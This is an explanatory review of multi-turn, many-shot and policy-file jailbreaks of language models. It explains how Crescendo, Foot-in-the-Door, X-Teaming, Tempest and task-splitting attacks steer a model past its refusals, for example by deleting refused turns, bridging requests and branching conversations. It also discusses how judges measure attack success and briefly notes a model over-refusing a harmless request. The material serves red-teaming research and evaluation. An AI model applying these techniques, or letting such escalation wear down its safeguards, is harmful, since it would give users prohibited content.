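# Multi-turn, many-shot and policy-file jailbreaks: how they work and which defences hold

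## What are these three attacks, and what do they exploit?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. People have looked for jailbreaks since ChatGPT was first released. Some encode the request, and others add a string of nonsense characters found by a computer search.

These three jailbreaks use readable text and exploit how a chat model processes a conversation. In gradual escalation, the user moves from harmless requests towards a prohibited one over several real turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply. A many-shot prompt is a single prompt containing dozens or hundreds of fabricated exchanges in which an assistant complies. A policy-file prompt looks like a configuration or policy file.

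### One stream of text

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, every model of this type continues a sequence of tokens whether or not it was trained for chat, and a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". Before the model runs, software joins the messages and puts special markers, called role tags, between them. The usual roles are system, for the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt); user; assistant; and, in many products, tool, for web pages and the output of other programs.

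OpenAI (2025) documents the format of its gpt-oss models with a short arithmetic chat. Here is what the model receives, with a system prompt added and the format's markers put into words: *system message opens* Use a friendly tone. *message ends, user message opens* What is 2 + 2? *message ends, assistant message opens* 2 + 2 = 4. *message ends, user message opens* What about 9 / 2? *message ends, assistant message opens*. The sequence stops there, and the model writes what comes next.

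The model itself keeps no memory between turns. The second question makes sense only because the application resends the first question and its answer, and the model rereads everything. Hugging Face warns that without the last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

A model's context is all the text it reads before it answers: the system prompt, earlier turns, documents and the latest message. The context window is the maximum length of that text, in tokens. It limits how long a conversation can run and how many invented exchanges fit into one prompt. Hundreds of these exchanges fit easily in a window the size of a book, but not in one of a few pages.

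Role tags began as a formatting trick. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), early users typed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" so that a model would answer a question rather than follow it with another question. Developers later replaced the labels with formal tags that users do not control, and gradually gave them more functions. An assistant tag now marks text as the model's own output, which it should trust and continue, while a tool tag marks outside material, which it should use but never obey. Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user, then quoted text.

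Only training enforces the ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases, where a programmer can guarantee that the software never runs data as a command. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between data and commands.

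### Refusal training, and two accounts of why it fails

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some kinds of request, typically by rewarding the replies that human raters or another AI model prefer. This refusal training makes the model more likely to refuse requests that look harmful, but it does not remove what the model learnt in pretraining.

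In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for how safety training fails, one of which they called competing objectives. Training pushes a model to produce plausible text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would conflict with the first two aims. In one test, the prompt told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Instruction training favours obeying this harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal is very unlikely to follow such a phrase. To check that the phrase was responsible, they replaced it with a plain greeting, and the share of 32 harmful requests that GPT-4 answered fell from 22% to 6%. In another test, rules against the usual wording of a refusal got answers to 25% of the requests, while the opposite rules got none.

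The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that are unlike anything it learnt to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest case was Base64, which encodes ordinary text as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it, and answered 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less exposed, and mostly produced replies too confused to classify. Their examples also include requests for output in unusual formats, such as JSON, which is used for structured data. These are the closest of their examples to policy-file prompts.

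Wei and colleagues' strongest combination of techniques succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and for every request at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Those rates are now out of date, but their reasoning has held up better. They argued that larger models would not fix either problem, because the competition is built into the training objective and safety training has to cover each new capability. Training against particular attacks also had limits. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak they tried, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format (an over-refusal), and other attacks still got through.

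Wei and colleagues' evidence for the two explanations is indirect because they could observe commercial models only from outside. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the explanations to classify manual jailbreaks, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them only "a prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons for failure "remain insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination. Almost any successful jailbreak may fit one explanation or the other after the fact, so the explanations are useful when they predict which change to a prompt will make it fail, as they did with the swapped greeting.

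Wei and colleagues did not let attackers alter the message history, and they listed multi-turn attacks as an open question.

### Three ways to write the context

To see how the attacks differ, suppose a book club runs an assistant whose instructions forbid it to reveal the ending of a novel.

Gradual escalation would start with the novel's themes, go on to how one character changes, and then ask the assistant to say more about something in its own last answer. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, named after the best-known attack of this kind, stress that it uses the model's own outputs to steer the conversation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, write the loop formally. At turn *t* the attacker sends a query *q*ₜ. The model produces a reply *r*ₜ from that query and the history so far, *H*ₜ₋₁, and the pair then joins the history:

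*H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ ∪ {(*q*ₜ, *r*ₜ)}

Each reply becomes part of the model's next input. The attacker writes the queries but can only influence the replies, and has to adapt when the model refuses.

A many-shot attack uses a single prompt, so it doesn't need the model to cooperate over earlier turns. The attacker pastes in a hundred invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant gives away the endings of other novels, and puts the real question last. The attack, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The same ability lets an ordinary user show a model three sample invoices and get a fourth in the same layout.

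In a policy-file attack, the attacker sends a message laid out like a settings file, in a format such as XML, JSON or INI, that lists discussing endings as permitted. The prompt doesn't continue a conversation, real or invented. It influences the assistant by looking like a document with authority over it. Policy Puppetry is the best-known version.

In gradual escalation, the earlier replies sit under real assistant tags because the model wrote them. A many-shot or policy-file prompt can sit entirely under a user tag, whatever it imitates, and a model that strictly followed the tags would treat all of it as the user's words. A filter that checks one message at a time receives the whole of a many-shot or policy-file prompt, but with gradual escalation it may receive only a series of innocent questions.

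One hypothesis is that all three attacks exploit the same weakness: whether a model complies with a request depends on the surrounding text, which the attacker writes or steers. Some of the best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's role tag from a model's internal activations. The training text was identical under every tag, so only the tag could make a difference. In a conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages in the style of a model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, both under the correct tags and when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags.

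The effect carries over to behaviour. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests in a user's message, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they rewrote the reasoning to keep its argument but drop its characteristic style, the success rate fell to 10%.

That result is strong, but it concerns only one kind of imitation. The classifiers covered four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether other families of attack work the same way. Mistaken identity also cannot fully explain gradual escalation, where the assistant's replies are genuine. The broader hypothesis would be doubtful if an attack worked just as well with the surrounding text shuffled or cut, given the same number of tries.

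### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the person typing is the attacker. Prompt injection, in its usual sense, involves a third party who plants text where a model will read it while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter is the victim, and the approval contains nothing that safety training teaches models to refuse.

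People confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as the programmer Willison (2024) complained, and official usage of the terms overlaps too. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, but calls it "direct prompt injection" when that user's instructions follow more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. Ye and colleagues count any jailbreak that impersonates a more privileged role as prompt injection, including those that imitate system prompts or fake assistant history. Their definition covers many-shot prompts and policy-file prompts that pose as system instructions, but not gradual escalation.

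### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge, either a person or a model, decides that the reply counts as harmful compliance. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand, but most studies now use a model. Li and colleagues distinguish this judge from the monitor in a live product, which has to act during the conversation and may see only part of it.

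The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it counts goals reached, however many attempts each one took. If a single try works with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. At *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, a number of tries they found in a published comparison, that comes to 98%. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 test requests, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one reply as a success. Some of those requests were harmless, which inflates the figure, but a best-of-50 rate still isn't comparable to a one-try rate.

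Errors by the judge distort the number further. Write α for the true success rate. The rate a study should expect to report is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

The judge's two error rates can differ from one model's replies to another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%.

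Real judges often err. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four of them with human labels on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges caught 65%, 17% and 6%. Adding a one-sentence refusal before the harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of their correct detections. Gao did not tune the instructions to these models and tested no frontier model, so better judges surely exist.

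Specialised judges can also be unreliable. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks and found that judges often did little better than chance. They labelled only replies that a first judge had already flagged, which made the sample harder than usual. Still, judges disagree in ordinary use. Their verdicts on individual replies correlate only moderately in *ShallowDefend* (2026), and on the multi-turn benchmark *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates from two recent judges differ by about 30% for the same models. Success rates can therefore be compared only roughly across papers, but much more reliably within one study that uses one judge and equal numbers of tries.

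## How does gradual escalation lead a model past its refusals?

Gradual escalation fills the context with text that makes a prohibited request look ordinary when it arrives, and the model writes much of that text itself. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced the Crescendo attack.

A Crescendo conversation starts with a general, harmless question related to the attacker's goal. Each later message asks for a little more about something in the model's last reply, often without naming the goal. In the book club example, the user never asks how the novel ends.

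If the model refuses, the attacker deletes the refused message (in ChatGPT, by editing it) and tries a milder one. This also removes the refusal, so the context shows only a user asking questions and an assistant answering them.

Russinovich and colleagues first ran the attack by hand against seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with up to four attempts at each of ten tasks. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 pairings of model and task, though in two of them a filter in Google's chat service blocked the finished text. The tasks ranged from weapon instructions to a rant full of swearing, so the successes varied in seriousness.

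### The automated version

To test Crescendo on a larger scale, Russinovich and colleagues wrote a program, Crescendomation, that uses GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. The attacker receives a description of the technique, some examples, the target's latest reply and a summary of the earlier ones, and writes the next message. A second GPT-4 check corrects cases where the judge wrote that a reply completed the task but marked it as a failure because the content broke safety rules. After a refusal, the program deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's notes.

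Each run allowed ten rounds and ten retreats. The researchers ran the program ten times on each of 50 harmful requests and compared it with four earlier attacks. These are the average success rates per run:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| PAIR (a model keeps rewriting one prompt) | 40.0% | 33.0% |
| Many-shot prompt | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack (a prepared series of questions) | 35.6% | 42.4% |
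| Chain of Attack (another multi-turn method) | 22.0% | 24.0% |

In the abstract of their paper, published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Russinovich and colleagues report that Crescendo beat other attacks by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. Each figure is the gap between Crescendo's success rate and another attack's, divided by Crescendo's rate. For PAIR on GPT-4, that is (56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2, or 29%. In percentage points, Crescendo led by 16.2 to 34.2 on GPT-4 and 40.2 to 58.6 on Gemini Pro.

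Crescendo's lead shrinks if one success in ten runs is enough. By that measure, Crescendo reached 98% on GPT-4, compared with 86% for the many-shot prompt. On Gemini Pro, Crescendo reached 100%, compared with 92% for the Contextual Interaction Attack.

The comparison was also a little uneven. Russinovich and colleagues had no code for the many-shot attack, so they rebuilt it with fewer examples than its inventors suggested and took those examples from another dataset, which may have weakened it. Escalation also does not explain every success, since the quickest successful run on a separate set of 15 tasks sometimes took a single turn. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024.

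### Why the model goes along

Russinovich and colleagues argue that gradual escalation works because language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially their own. They tested this by trying to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word, a mild goal. They asked first for a general history of swearing, then for a history of one word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". Llama 2's refusals usually began with "I" and its agreements with "Sure", so they compared the probabilities of those two openings.

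The second request had a 36.2% chance of success on its own and a 99.99% chance after the first. The third had a 99.9% chance after the first two, but only a 17.3% chance after the second alone. When the third request named the word instead of saying "it", its chance of success fell below 1%, even after the first two.

The researchers then showed the model its previous reply one sentence at a time. The probability of agreement generally rose with each sentence, except one acknowledging that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence. The accumulated text therefore seems to have mattered more than any key phrase, although this was one short conversation with one old model.

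*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines how gradual escalation affects the internal activations of two small models, Llama 3 8B and the same model with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal representations when they resemble harmful output. The researchers took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final, harmful reply fixed while varying how many of the preceding turns the model read. They had trained a classifier to tell harmful from benign single-turn exchanges by the model's internal activations, and applied it to each token of the final reply.

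The wording of that reply stayed the same, but the classifier tended to label fewer of its tokens harmful as more turns preceded it. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn. The share of harmful labels rose again when a blunt version of the request replaced the whole conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that no message along the way contains enough harmful context to trigger a refusal, and that by the last turn the model represents even the prohibited reply as benign.

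This fits the behaviour, but the evidence is limited. The classifier learnt from single-turn exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it could be reacting to some other difference between those and long conversations. They also studied only five conversations, all of them successful attacks, and did not show that the benign-looking representation causes the model to comply.

Another of their tests addressed the idea that a model gives special weight to its own words. They put the entire history into a single user message, which removed the assistant tags. The classifier's results hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. When they hid the model's earlier replies, the classifier rated the final reply as more harmful in some conversations and about the same in others, which suggests that the user's questions accounted for much of the effect.

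Authorship may still matter. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source of a passage largely by its style, whatever the tags around it. An assistant's reply keeps its style when it is placed inside a user message, so the model may have treated the text as its own.

### Attacker, target and judge

Crescendomation is one case of a loop that Li and colleagues use to describe all multi-turn jailbreaks. It has three parts: an attacker with a goal *T*, a target model *V* and a judge *J*. For a single conversation, turn *t* goes like this:

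σₜ ∼ μ(· | σₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ₋₁)

*q*ₜ ∼ π(· | *T*, *H*ₜ₋₁, σₜ)

*r*ₜ ∼ *V*(· | *q*ₜ, *H*ₜ₋₁)

*s*ₜ = *J*(*r*ₜ, *T*)

The attacker updates its strategy σ based on the conversation so far, *H*, then writes a query *q* that suits the goal, the conversation and the strategy. The target replies with *r*, and the judge scores how well the reply meets the goal. The symbol ∼ means each step involves some chance, so the same attack can turn out differently each time. In the book club, the goal is the novel's ending, the strategy might be to talk about one character, and the judge checks whether the last reply gave the ending away.

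The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold at any turn within the limit, so each extra turn gives the attacker another chance.

Li and colleagues sort 45 published methods by where in this loop the attacker organises the harmful intent. The attacker can escalate the dialogue through the queries, refine the strategy σ, branch the conversation history into several versions, or split the goal itself across sessions. Some methods combine these. Crescendo, for example, both escalates the dialogue and refines its strategy. Most of the 45 methods escalate, eight branch, and three split the goal across sessions. The labels require some judgement. Two reviewers working independently agreed on 40 of the methods and settled the other five by discussion.

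### Escalating the dialogue: Foot-in-the-Door

Crescendo leaves the size of each step to the attacker. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead sets out an explicit sequence of escalating steps. The method is named after the finding in social psychology that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 study by Freedman and Fraser, people who had displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a big, obtrusive one.

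An auxiliary model writes a series of requests that runs from harmless to prohibited, and a program sends them to the target in order. After a refusal, the program removes the refused request and checks the target's previous reply. If that reply was more cautious than its request called for, the program prompts the target to revise it. Otherwise, it inserts a bridging request halfway between the last one that worked and the one that failed.

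With three attempts per goal, the method averaged a 94% success rate on JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 requests, across seven models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. Without bridging and revising, its success rate fell from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B. Escalation alone thus accounts for most of the effect, and bridging and revising matter more when a model refuses more often.

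Weng and colleagues describe the process as "self-corruption", in which the target's own replies wear down its alignment. Their transfer test gives reason to doubt that the replies must be the target's own. They recorded successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, including its replies, and gave them to other models. The attack worked 70% of the time on GPT-4o mini, which had written none of those replies, compared with 95% when the attack adapted to that model directly. Russinovich and colleagues reused only the questions from conversations with other models. Success stayed at 90% or more for one task and dropped to almost nothing for others. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the replies matter to the attack whichever model wrote them.

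The analogy with people may also be limited. A person who puts up a small sign may come to see themselves differently, whereas a chat model carries only the text from one turn to the next. Weng and colleagues call their analysis of the phenomenon preliminary.

The 94% also depends heavily on the judge. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-ran several multi-turn attacks on 159 requests. With GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 86.8% of them according to the judge adapted from the original method, but on 17.6% when three judges all had to agree. The same requirement lowered Crescendo's rate only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Multi-turn attacks often end in partial answers, and judges differ on how complete an answer must be to count as a success.

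### Refining the strategy: X-Teaming

Human attackers change their approach when one fails, and *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a team of model-based agents. One agent plans the conversation, and others write the messages, score the replies and rewrite messages that did poorly. The program can also abandon a plan and try another. The researchers reported success rates of up to 98.1%, and 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model.

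Li and colleagues built three versions of X-Teaming to find out how much the planning contributes. The fixed version follows a single plan. The adaptive version uses a simple algorithm to choose from a pool of plans, mostly picking whichever has scored best but occasionally trying another. In the agent-based version, a language model reads the entire history and reasons about what to do next. All three had seven turns and the same number of retries, and were tested on requests from JailbreakBench.

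| Target | Fixed | Adaptive | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

Success rose at each step on every target. With about 100 requests per model, DeepSeek-V3's four-point rise from fixed to adaptive could easily be chance, but the agent-based version's success rate was at least 20 points higher than the fixed version's on every target. The experiment cannot show which change was responsible, because the number of plans, the way of choosing among them and the kind of attacker changed together across the three designs.

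Zhang and colleagues' results make the case for planning less clear. The researchers gave each attack at most ten exchanges with the target and three retries per turn, did not let it start over, and counted it as successful only when all three judges agreed.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
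| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 22.6% |

Crescendo, which uses a single general strategy, beat X-Teaming on three of the four models and lost only on GPT-5, the hardest target. The rules put X-Teaming at a disadvantage, though, because it could not start again with a new plan. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment that allowed repeated runs and gave both attacks X-Teaming's rules for revising messages and deciding when to retry. Crescendo's message-writer, with some randomness added, reached a high success rate within a few runs. X-Teaming's success rate rose more slowly as it worked through its plans, and the two ended up at about the same level.

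The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they use the word "fixed" differently. Li and colleagues' fixed version follows one plan and never revises it. Crescendo has a fixed general approach but writes each message in response to the target's last reply. When Zhang and colleagues replaced individual components of Crescendo with those of other attacks, changing the part that writes the messages weakened it most. The two strongest attacks in their comparison, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write messages during the conversation, while the other three prepare them beforehand. Responding to the target's replies probably matters more than having many plans.

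Planning still seems to help. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's message-writing with X-Teaming's rules for revising and restarting, and the hybrid outperformed both methods on 19 of 21 models. *PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026) describes a later method built around planning, which divides an attack into an opening, a planning phase and a finish. Its attack success rate was 81.4% on OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% on Claude Opus 4.1, two 2025 models with a reputation for resisting jailbreaks.

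### Branching into parallel conversations: Tempest

Crescendo follows one line of conversation and backs up when it gets stuck, while Tempest explores several at once. At each turn, Tempest sends multiple alternative messages, each starting its own branch, and checks the replies for partial compliance. When the target has conceded something small, the program works that concession into later messages (Zhou and Arel, *TEMPEST*).

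Suppose the book club's assistant refuses to discuss the last chapter in one branch but mentions in another that the heroine writes a letter in that chapter. The attacker can then ask about the letter. Branching differs from retrying because the attacker uses what one branch reveals in another. Li and colleagues do not count a method as branching if it only produces several independent prompts. The target has no access to the other branches, so the conversation it receives may look ordinary.

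Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Siege*, an earlier version of the same work, reported success on 100% of JailbreakBench requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97% with GPT-4, both in "a single multi-turn run". But one run of a branching attack contains many attempts, so it isn't comparable to one Crescendo conversation. Comparing the number of messages sent is fairer, and Zhou and Arel also found that their method used fewer messages than Crescendo.

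According to *zochi publishes a paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an AI research system named Zochi produced Tempest after humans chose only the general area of research.

### Splitting a task into innocent parts

A hypothetical assistant for crossword fans may help with individual clues but must not give out a completed puzzle. Thirty people each open a new chat and ask about one clue. The assistant is right to answer each of them, but the thirty people then meet and combine their answers to complete the puzzle.

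A single attacker can ask all thirty questions. If they ask them in one conversation, the pattern is visible, and a careful assistant might see by the fifteenth question where they are leading. Li and colleagues class this as a form of dialogue escalation. If the attacker asks the questions in separate sessions, no conversation contains the pattern, and the prohibited result exists only where the attacker combines the answers.

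One example from Li and colleagues is *Prompt, Divide, and Conquer* (2025) by Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, which splits a request for a program into separate functions and assembles the replies into working code. Another example targets an agent that can use tools, and combines the parts through files the agent saves as it works.

When a task is split well, the model never receives a prohibited request, whereas Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door make such a request look acceptable in context. Better refusal training would do little to stop splitting, because a model that refused the individual parts would also refuse many ordinary users. Success is also harder to measure, because no single reply looks wrong and a judge has to score the assembled result.

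Some goals cannot be split into harmless parts, and the attacker must know enough to design the pieces and fit them together. It is unclear how much these limits matter in practice. Li and colleagues ran controlled experiments on escalation and strategy refinement, but found no implementations of branching or session-splitting whose components they could test in the same way.

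## Is it the order of the turns or the number of attempts that matters?

A conversation that escalates gradually differs from a single blunt request in several ways at once. The requests come in a deliberate order, the model reads more text before the prohibited request, and the attacker gets more chances, because any reply along the way may contain the prohibited content.

Li and colleagues name two possible explanations for why these attacks work. The organisation hypothesis is that success depends on how the attacker arranges the requests, even if the amount of text stays the same. The accumulation hypothesis is that a long history weakens a model's refusals however the attacker arranges it. Another possible explanation is that a model's replies vary from one try to the next, so an attacker who asks often enough may eventually get what they want.

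Ordinary attack records cannot show whether the order of the turns or the number of attempts matters, because attackers stop once they succeed. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models. The successful ones took 3.3 turns on average, and every failure ran to the limit of eight. This difference is therefore not evidence that long conversations protect a model.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that under the usual rule, which counts a success at any turn, an attack with *N* turns resembles a single-turn attack with *N* attempts. It proposes scoring only the last turn, which gives both kinds of attack one attempt but misses cases where the model provided the content earlier and the attacker carried on without noticing. Li and colleagues kept the usual rule, so they needed a comparison in which the attacker gets several chances but doesn't escalate.

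### Asking again

Li and colleagues tested four models on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. In one condition, the attacker made the request once. In another, the attacker reworded it slightly after each refusal and tried again, up to ten times in the same conversation. In the third, the attacker escalated gradually using Foot-in-the-Door, also within ten turns.

| Target | One direct request | Reworded and repeated | Escalation |
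|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating a request raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points over a direct request, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62. Repetition is therefore a poor attack, and length alone does not seem to help much either, since the repeated requests also produced a long conversation.

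The experiment gives weaker evidence about whether the number of attempts matters. All the rewordings went into one conversation, so the model's earlier refusals were in its context each time. Foot-in-the-Door removes refused requests from the history, leaving a history in which the model complied. Models tend to continue the pattern in their context, so the repeated requests may have failed partly because the refusals were still there.

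A fairer test would compare escalation with ten separate attempts, each in a fresh conversation. On GPT-4o, if the attempts were independent, a 12% success rate on one would become at most 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%, on ten, which is about what escalation achieved. The real figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, because some requests would work almost every time and others almost never. The same calculation gives at most 40% on Llama 3.3 70B, slightly below escalation's 44%, and a maximum above 98% on the other two models. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their results don't show how much of escalation's lead would remain.

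The measured success rate also depends on the choice of judge. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. Li and colleagues used a different judging prompt but only one judge, and some of their successes may be partial answers.

### Changing the order

Li and colleagues' other experiment keeps the number of turns fixed and changes the order. It uses a method called MRCJ, which asks a series of preparatory questions before the prohibited one. A published dataset grades these questions by how malicious they are. The researchers compared three schedules on seven open models, with 50 prohibited requests:

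- questions of steadily rising malice;
- mild questions, reused throughout;
- questions of mixed malice in random order.

The mild schedule is as long as the rising one but does not escalate. The random schedule draws on the same range of questions as the rising one, but in random order.

On Llama 3, the rising schedule succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for mild repetition and 48% for random order. The gap of at least 17 requests out of 50 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

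The evidence from the other models is weaker. Li and colleagues write that the rising schedule had the highest success rate on every model, but their figures show it tying with one of the alternatives on Mistral and on both Vicuna models. Two of these ties are at 100%, where no schedule could have done better, so they provide little evidence either way. On the remaining three models, the rising schedule succeeded on two to four more requests than the next-best schedule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

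Order can matter a great deal, but the experiment shows this clearly on only one of the seven models, all of which date from 2023 or 2024. A rising schedule always puts the most malicious preparatory question immediately before the prohibited one, while a random schedule often puts a milder question there. The rising schedule's advantage might therefore come from the gradual increase across all the questions or just from the last preparatory question.

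### Giving the attacker more room to search

Zhang and colleagues varied how many tries an attack gets. They ran five attacks on 159 requests, first with the settings the attacks' inventors recommended and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges and no restarts.

| Attack | GPT-4o, large budget | GPT-4o, small budget | GPT-5, large budget | GPT-5, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
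| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |

Each attack used its own judge, so the table is useful for comparing budgets but not attacks. Crescendo appeared to do better on GPT-4o with the smaller budget, but the difference was eight requests, which gives an idea of the random variation.

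The success rates of X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker all fell substantially. These attacks are built to search. X-Teaming restarts with new plans, Chain of Attack backtracks repeatedly, and ActorBreaker switches between subjects related to the goal. Their success rates therefore partly measure how long the researchers let the search run.

Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door changed much less. Even the small budget allows ten exchanges, so the smaller change doesn't show that extra tries are useless to them. In Russinovich and colleagues' original tests, Crescendo did far better when one success in ten runs was enough.

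Success depends on more than the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues swapped parts of Crescendo for those of other attacks under a fixed budget and found that the part that writes the messages mattered most. Improving the other two parts they tested, one that rewrites failed messages and one that decides when to continue, retry or restart, brought only moderate gains.

An attack uses extra chances by rewriting and retrying, so this suggests that the content of the attacker's messages matters more than additional attempts. The researchers kept the best version of each part for the next comparison and did not test every combination, so the ranking might not hold for an attack with a different design.

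Li and colleagues found a similar division in ActorAttack, an earlier method by the team behind ActorBreaker. It prepares several conversations that approach the same goal through different subjects. Raising the number of subjects from one to five increased success on all three models tested, but each added subject helped less than the one before. Li and colleagues think the extra subjects mainly improve the odds of finding a conversation that works. Removing the chain of reasoning that connects each subject to the goal substantially reduced success on every model.

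An average can also hide the fact that extra turns help only some types of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether AI agents make unauthorised payments. At three of its difficulty levels, attacks using forged receipts succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn trials and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn trials. Other types of attack gained almost nothing from extra turns. False claims of authority, for example, succeeded in 5 of 18,885 single-turn trials and 13 of 17,666 multi-turn trials. The benchmark covers one kind of task and counts completed payments, not refusals, and the paper warns against generalising from it. Still, its advice to report results by technique seems sensible.

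*MultiBreak* makes a more equal comparison by giving single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same harmful requests one attempt each. The multi-turn versions succeed more often. But they were selected because they had already worked on a set of target models, and the models that wrote the prompts were trained on those successes. The result therefore shows that effective multi-turn prompts exist, but not that a typical one beats a typical single-turn request.

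### How much of the conversation does an attack need?

An attack that took many turns to find may still work with fewer. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this by cutting the beginning off attacks that had already worked.

Suppose an attack took five queries. The researchers open a new conversation, send only the last query, and have a judge score the result. They do the same with the last two queries, the last three, and so on. They leave the wording of the queries unchanged, but the target model writes new replies each time. The effective horizon is the smallest number of queries that gets as far as the original attack did, within a small tolerance:

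*H*ₑ = min { *k* : *ṽ*ₖ ≥ *v* − ε }

Here *v* is the original score, *ṽ*ₖ is the score from replaying the last *k* queries, and ε is the tolerance. If replaying the last two of five queries reaches the original score, within the tolerance, the effective horizon is 2, or 0.4 of the original length. If no replay does, the horizon is undefined.

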